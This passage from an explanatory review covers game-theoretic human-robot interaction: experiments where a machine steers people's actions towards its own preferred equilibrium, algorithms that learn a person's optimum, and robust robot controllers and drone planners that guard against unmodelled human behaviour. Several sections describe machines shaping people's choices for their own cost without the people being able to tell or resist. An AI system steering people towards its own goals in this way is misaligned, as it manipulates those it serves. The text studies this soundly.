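The person's average action fell from near 0.2 to about 0.04, which did not differ significantly from the target (P = 0.07), and the machine's cost fell from about 0.02 to 0.004. The machine's final slope was about 0.53, still above 5/11, or 0.45 (P = 0.01). Ten rounds were slightly too few, since even with perfect gradient estimates the rule would have reached only about 0.47. The statistics also need checking, because the reported t values, effect sizes and P values fit about ten observations, not the stated 20 participants. The shift is nonetheless large,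 with the final actions 2.5 standard deviations away from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

The person's predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 as the machine steers, but stays below the Nash equilibrium's 0.144. A machine could get a similar result in the first experiment by choosing a middle speed, so that it follows about 5/11 of the way while the person tests a movement. In Isa and colleagues' 2024 game without the map, the machine's cost was indeed close to zero at the middle speed.

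### Other starting points and other costs

Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a machine that initially ignored the person (L = 0). From the fourth update on, the range covering the middle half of people's actions included the target. In another version, with 18 people, the machine's preferred point took nine positions, and play again moved to it.

They also repeated all three experiments with a non-quadratic cost for the person,

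c_H = 1 − 2(1 − h)^0.175 (h + 1.1m)^0.5,

and 20 people in each. The machine's cost had a similar form in the first two experiments and was the squared distance from its target in the third. The predicted action for the person is 0.59 at the Nash equilibrium, 0.43 at the Stackelberg equilibrium and 0.39 with consistent conjectures, and the machine's target in the third experiment was 0.5. People's actions shifted in the predicted order. In this game, consistent conjectures are bad for both players. The person's cost is −0.60, compared with −0.85 at the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's is −0.61 compared with −0.87. Correctly anticipating each other's reactions therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

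Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) published a journal version of the study under the same title in *Scientific Reports*.

### The same method in the person's service

A machine can use a sloped policy to find what the person wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine share a cost, ½h² + ½m² in the scalar version, but only the person can see its value. The machine keeps estimates ĥ and m̂ of the best pair of actions, and each round has two trials.

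In one trial, the machine holds m at m̂, and the person's response becomes the new ĥ. In the other, it plays m = m̂ + (h − ĥ), so the person can change m by moving away from ĥ. If ĥ is already correct at 0 but m̂ is wrongly 0.4, the person minimises ½h² + ½(0.4 + h)² and chooses h = −0.2. This changes m to 0.2, which becomes the new m̂. The error in m̂ halves in every round without the machine ever measuring the cost.

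Eighty people played the scalar game for ten rounds from eight different starting estimates, and 20 people played each of three versions with more dimensions. In all four versions, the estimates converged to the optimum and closely matched the simulations. Isa and colleagues suggest exoskeletons as an application, since the wearer's energy use is hard to measure continuously. But the experimenters chose the cost and displayed it throughout. Exoskeleton wearers would have to notice small differences in effort, and might respond too inconsistently for the machine to learn from them.

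### What people can and cannot protect themselves against

People found their best action in all of these games without knowing the machine's cost. Because they did not know it, however, they could not tell whether the machine was adjusting its policy for its own benefit or for theirs. In each trial they found the lowest point of the cost curve they faced, and in the third experiment the machine set that curve.

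To resist, a person would have to look beyond the current trial, perhaps accepting a higher cost now so that the machine learns a different policy. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine could then reason one level higher, which leads back to Harsanyi's regress. They did not observe this, but the experiments gave people little chance to resist, because they lasted 10 to 14 minutes and people could not see the machine's actions.

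Steering also depends on people's responses settling predictably. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers no-regret learners, whose average result eventually approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. It proves that a player cannot learn to steer every such learner to a Stackelberg equilibrium without further assumptions about how the learner adapts. Chasnov and colleagues, for example, assume that people reach their best response within one trial. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies a related problem in continuous games, where a principal estimates the gradients of several agents' costs from their equilibrium responses and uses the estimates to set incentives.

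### From one number to a moving robot

The first experiment suggests a problem for robots that quickly adapt to a person's gain. Such a robot makes the person a Stackelberg leader, and a leader in the scalar LQ game does best to stop pushing. If the robot's weight is 5 and the person's is 8, stopping lowers the person's cost from 2 to 1.79 and raises the robot's from 1 to 2.24. In Flipse's steering experiment, people did less with the complementary robot than with the mirroring one, which fits this pattern.

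Nobody has tested on a moving robot whether faster adaptation shifts people from Nash to Stackelberg play. Hafs and colleagues showed that changing a wrist robot's cost function changes how hard people work, but they fitted the data with a Nash model and did not vary how fast the robot learned. People may also have trouble discovering how a robot reacts to them, because with a heavy load the effect of a push appears later and mixes with the effects of earlier pushes, whereas in the static game an action changes the cost at once.

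Work on muscle-controlled interfaces comes closer to a dynamic game. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes an experiment in which people used forearm muscle signals to make a cursor follow a moving target. An adaptive decoder converted the signals into the cursor's velocity, so the system had a state that carried over from one moment to the next. The underlying thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, reports that the game model predicted the outcome of this joint adaptation and that properties of the interface affected how people behaved. However, the user and the decoder had the same objective, so the experiment did not test whether a machine could steer people towards a different goal.

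In a dynamic system, the speed of adaptation can also affect stability. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, models of brain–machine interfaces can become unstable when the user and the algorithm learn at mismatched rates. In the static game, the machine could copy the person 60 times a second without risk of instability. A robot that reacted as quickly to a person's force, with even a small delay, might start to oscillate, so the speed that would make the person a leader may be unsafe.

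## Robots that guard against a person they cannot model

The robots described so far rely on a model of the person, such as a cost function, a learning rule or a predictable response to the machine. Someone who is tired, distracted or has changed their mind may not fit that model. A robot can instead plan for a range of behaviour without working out what the person wants. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues (2025), in *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts*, apply this approach to a robot that moves an object together with a person, and Christie and Losey apply it to robots that have to keep out of a person's way.

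### Ruling out behaviours

In Bianchin and colleagues' game, the robot knows A and B₁ and measures the state, its rate of change and its own force. It doesn't know the person's cost, their gain K₂ or the effect of their force, B₂. The motion obeys

ẋ = Ax + B₁u₁ − B₂K₂x + w̃,

where w̃ contains outside disturbances and the person's departures from a steady policy. The designer has to supply a bound on w̃. The robot then keeps every value of the product B₂K₂ that could have produced all its measurements with w̃ inside the bound. The robot doesn't need to separate the person's strength from their gain, because only the product affects the motion.

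Suppose the bound on w̃ in the scalar game is 0.3. At x = 1, the robot subtracts its own push from the observed motion and gets a remainder of −2.1, so the person's gain must be between 1.8 and 2.4. A remainder of −0.9 at x = 0.5 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4, which rules out nothing new. A remainder of −1.8 at x = 1 gives 1.5 to 2.1, which narrows the range to 1.8 to 2.1. With several unknown entries, the possible values form a region with flat sides, and each informative measurement removes part of it. The region is bounded once the measured states span the state space.

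### One gain for every possible partner

The robot then needs a single gain K₁ that works with every partner in the region. It looks for K₁ and a positive definite matrix W that satisfy, at every corner of the region,

(A − Mᵢ − B₁K₁)W + W(A − Mᵢ − B₁K₁)ᵀ + I ⪯ 0.

Here Mᵢ is the value of B₂K₂ at corner i, and ⪯ 0 means that the left side is negative semidefinite. This inequality guarantees stability with the partner at that corner. Every other partner in the region is a weighted average of corners, and the left side is linear in Mᵢ, so the inequality holds for them too. Substituting Y = K₁W makes the problem linear in the unknowns, and a standard convex solver finds the solution with the lowest bound on the robot's cost. Because the same W is used for every corner, the system stays stable even if the person's gain changes over time within the region.

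Bianchin and colleagues also prove that, with persistent excitation, an ellipsoid around the region settles to a limited size and the robot's policy becomes an ε-Nash strategy. If the person plays their equilibrium policy, the robot could then lower its own cost by at most ε by changing its policy. Their formula for ε is doubtful because it compares two gains along the same path, although changing the gain would change the path.

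Both results depend on the bound on w̃. If it is too tight, the robot may rule out the real person and lose the guarantee, while a loose bound keeps the region large and the robot cautious. The bound is hard to choose because w̃ includes the person's adaptation to the robot. If the person's gain drifts by ΔK, w̃ contains the term B₂ΔKx, which grows with the distance from the target.

The number of corners can also become a problem. With six states, B₂K₂ has 36 entries, and a box in 36 dimensions has about 69 billion corners. The designer therefore needs to know which parts of the motion the person can affect. For an arm that moves along a line, the person affects only the acceleration, which leaves two unknown numbers.

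### The simulated arm

Bianchin and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on the arm-reaching model, with an inertia of 6 kilograms. The simulated person had a gain of [2.69, 1.37] on distance and velocity, and added a force of 0.8 cos(2πt)e^(−0.2t) to represent someone still settling into the task. The robot took a measurement every 0.01 seconds and updated its gain every 0.03 seconds. Its gain settled at [14.10, 12.52], compared with [13.81, 12.05] at the Nash equilibrium, so it responded 2 to 4 per cent more strongly than it needed to. (The paper gives the scaling factor for the person's force as 0.5, but its equilibrium gains fit a value of about 0.8.)

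In a second test, which like the first involved no person, learning stopped after six measurements. The robust controller stabilised the arm with all four of the most extreme partners still possible, while a controller based on the average estimate became unstable with one of them. The first result follows from the theorem, since the robust controller is designed for exactly those partners. The second is more informative because it shows that a reasonable estimate can be dangerous when data are scarce.

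### When it matters who commits first

A drone that flies around someone at work faces a different problem, because the person may walk anywhere. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interaction via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, treat the person as an opponent who tries to raise the robot's cost. The journal version, *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2026), bases the method on the upper value of this zero-sum game. If J(u, w) is the robot's cost when the robot carries out the plan u and the person carries out w, then

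upper value = min over u of max over w of J(u, w),

lower value = max over w of min over u of J(u, w).

For the upper value, the robot commits to a plan and the person responds in the most harmful way. For the lower value, the person commits and the robot responds. The upper value is never below the lower one, because a player does at least as well by responding as by committing.

The two values are equal if the sets of possible actions are convex and bounded and J is convex in u and concave in w. Convexity in u means that the value of J for a plan halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their values. Avoiding a person violates this condition, because passing on either side can be safe when going straight ahead is not.

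Suppose the drone and the person choose positions u and w between −1 and 1, and the drone's cost is e^(−(u−w)²), which is highest when they meet. If the drone commits first, the person can go to the same place, so the upper value is 1. If the person commits first, the worst they can do to the drone is stand in the middle. The drone then moves to one end, so the lower value is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

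Nonlinear dynamics can create a gap even when the cost is quadratic in position. For example, the squared distance to a goal alternately rises and falls as a steering angle increases, so it is neither convex nor concave in the angle. A linear-quadratic approximation does not capture the gap, and a plan that is robust in the approximate game may not be robust in the real one.

The upper value can also be too pessimistic. It lets the person respond to the robot's entire plan, but the real robot replans at every step and can react to what the person does.

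### Improving a linear-quadratic plan by sampling

Christie and Losey call their method Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games (MCLQ). The robot first solves an LQ approximation of the zero-sum game and simulates the resulting gains, which gives an initial sequence of actions for each player. It then improves both sequences by random search:

1. Change the person's sequence at random. Keep the change if it raises J. If it lowers J by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−βd).
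2. After N attempts, change the robot's sequence at random. Keep the change if it lowers J, and otherwise apply the same rule in reverse.
3. Repeat both steps M times.

With β = 10, the search accepts a change that is worse by 0.1 with probability 0.37. Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape plans that are only locally optimal. The robot repeats the search at every time step but solves the LQ approximation only once.

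The designer can also limit the search to human action sequences whose squared distance from a predicted sequence is at most λ. As λ increases from near zero, the robot goes from relying on its prediction to guarding against almost any human action sequence.

Christie and Losey calculate that, in one four-dimensional example, the probability of ending within one unit of the best plan approaches 99 per cent as the search continues. The calculation assumes that J is convex in u and concave in w, so there is no gap between the values. When there is a gap, the listed algorithm has a further weakness, because it tests each change to the robot's plan against the person's last response rather than the best response to the new plan. In the example with positions, the drone can lower J by moving away from the person, but then the next round moves the person towards the drone again. The search may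 cycle in this way, and the final plan then depends on when it stops.

### Simulations and a drone

Christie and Losey compared MCLQ with two LQ methods, including Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm, and with an exact solution. They ran 100 simulations in each of three settings. When two points moved in a plane with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, all the methods had similar costs, as expected. MCLQ did better than the LQ methods in a driving task and in a task with two seven-jointed arms, and it also took the least computing time. The exact solution took more than an hour for driving and could not be computed for the arms. The simulated people pursued their own goals with some randomness, so these costs are from ordinary encounters, not the worst case.

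In simulations with up to ten people, a larger λ led to fewer collisions but longer routes. In another 1,089 runs, the simulated people ignored, avoided or followed the robot. There were generally fewer collisions when the robot's prediction matched their behaviour, so even a cautious robot benefits from a good model.

In the user study, 24 people walked between stations to collect blocks and build a Lego tower while a small drone circled the central station. Each person spent five minutes with MCLQ and five with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm, without knowing which was which, and the order was balanced across participants. The study counted a "collision" whenever the drone came within half a metre of the person.

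| Measure | Result with MCLQ | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | fewer | < 0.001 |
| Circuits completed | no significant difference | 0.14 |
| Rated safety | higher | < 0.05 |
| Rated attentiveness | higher | < 0.05 |
| Rated predictability | no significant difference | 0.073 |

The reported F values don't match the P values, but they roughly do if read as t values. The tests on collisions and circuits also have 86 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated trials with the same person as independent. The study supports MCLQ over one LQ planner, but it did not include a robot that learns about the person during the task, so it can't show whether guarding against a person works better than learning about them.

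### What caution costs

People rarely do the most harmful thing they can, so a robot that always prepares for it may waste effort or get little done. But a robot that relies on an estimate can fail badly when someone behaves unexpectedly. The scalar game shows both problems. Suppose the robot has a weight of 5 and has only a range for the person's gain, from −1 to 4, where a negative gain means the person pushes away from the target.

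| What the robot plans for | Robot's gain | Cost if the person's gain is 2 | Cost if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle of the range, 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 16.7 |
| The worst case, −1 | 3.45 | 1.55 | 3.45 |

If the gain can only be 2 or −1, caution lowers the expected cost once the chance of resistance is above about 4 per cent. Caution adds less to the cost when data narrow the range of possible gains. After the three measurements in the earlier example, the range is 1.8 to 2.1, and planning for the worst case raises the cost by less than 0.1 per cent compared with knowing the true gain.

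The table leaves out the person's reaction. If the robot's gain rises to 3.45, a person with a weight of 8 does best to cut their own gain from 2 to about 1. A cautious robot may therefore take over the task, which would defeat the purpose of rehabilitation.

### Between an estimate and the worst case

Several methods try to keep the protection while giving up less performance. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) has each player plan against an imaginary opponent who replaces the other players' actions u with d and incurs a penalty of m‖d − u‖². A very large m gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a smaller m makes the player more cautious. If m is too small, the opponent can drive the player's cost to infinity. Coupled Riccati equations still give the solution, but to compute it a player must know the other players' cost functions.

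They simulated a three-step game 100,000 times, with m = 1.2 for player 1. In each run, player 2 added a random constant to its equilibrium action.

| Percentile of player 1's cost | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 3.82 | 10.80 |
| Robust policy | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 3.01 | 8.12 |

Caution made the good outcomes slightly worse and the bad ones much better. In some games, it also lowered the players' total cost when nobody deviated. Cautious players push harder, which offsets their incentive to leave work to each other. In the scalar game, the total cost also fell when player 1 underestimated player 2's weight and pushed harder.

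*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a learned model to predict how a person will respond to the robot's plan. The robot then plans for the worst case among only the actions that the model predicts are likely. In 1,000 simulated trials in which a human arm and a robot arm reached for objects on a table, this robot took 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9 per cent of trials. A robot that guarded against every possible action took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4 per cent. The difference of five collisions could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time could not. With no safety method, the collision rate was 28.5 per cent. Worst-case planning was also slower and used more effort than N-PACE in the simulated intersections.

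In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, the robot infers during the interaction how closely the person is following its game model, and guards against fewer possible human actions when the model fits well. Bianchin and colleagues' 2026 estimator could support a similar controller because it measures its own uncertainty, but they have not built one.

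### Evidence for choosing between them

None of these studies compared an estimating robot with a guarding one in the same task with real people. To choose between them, a designer would first need recordings of people doing the task, to measure how often they leave the range the robot plans for and how much harm results. The scalar game's threshold of 4 per cent depends entirely on those two quantities. The designer would also need to know how quickly the data narrow the range. If a reach ends before the robot has six useful measurements, an estimate has little time to become reliable.

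The next step would be to test both kinds of robot with the same people and include surprises, for example by asking some participants to let go or change targets halfway. Average cost would not be enough to judge the results, because caution mostly affects the rare bad outcomes. Counting collisions alone would not work either, because researchers would need about 10,000 runs with each robot to reliably distinguish collision rates of 1.4 and 1.9 per cent. A study with people would have to count more frequent events, such as approaches to within half a metre, as in Christie and Losey, and check that these events predict collisions.
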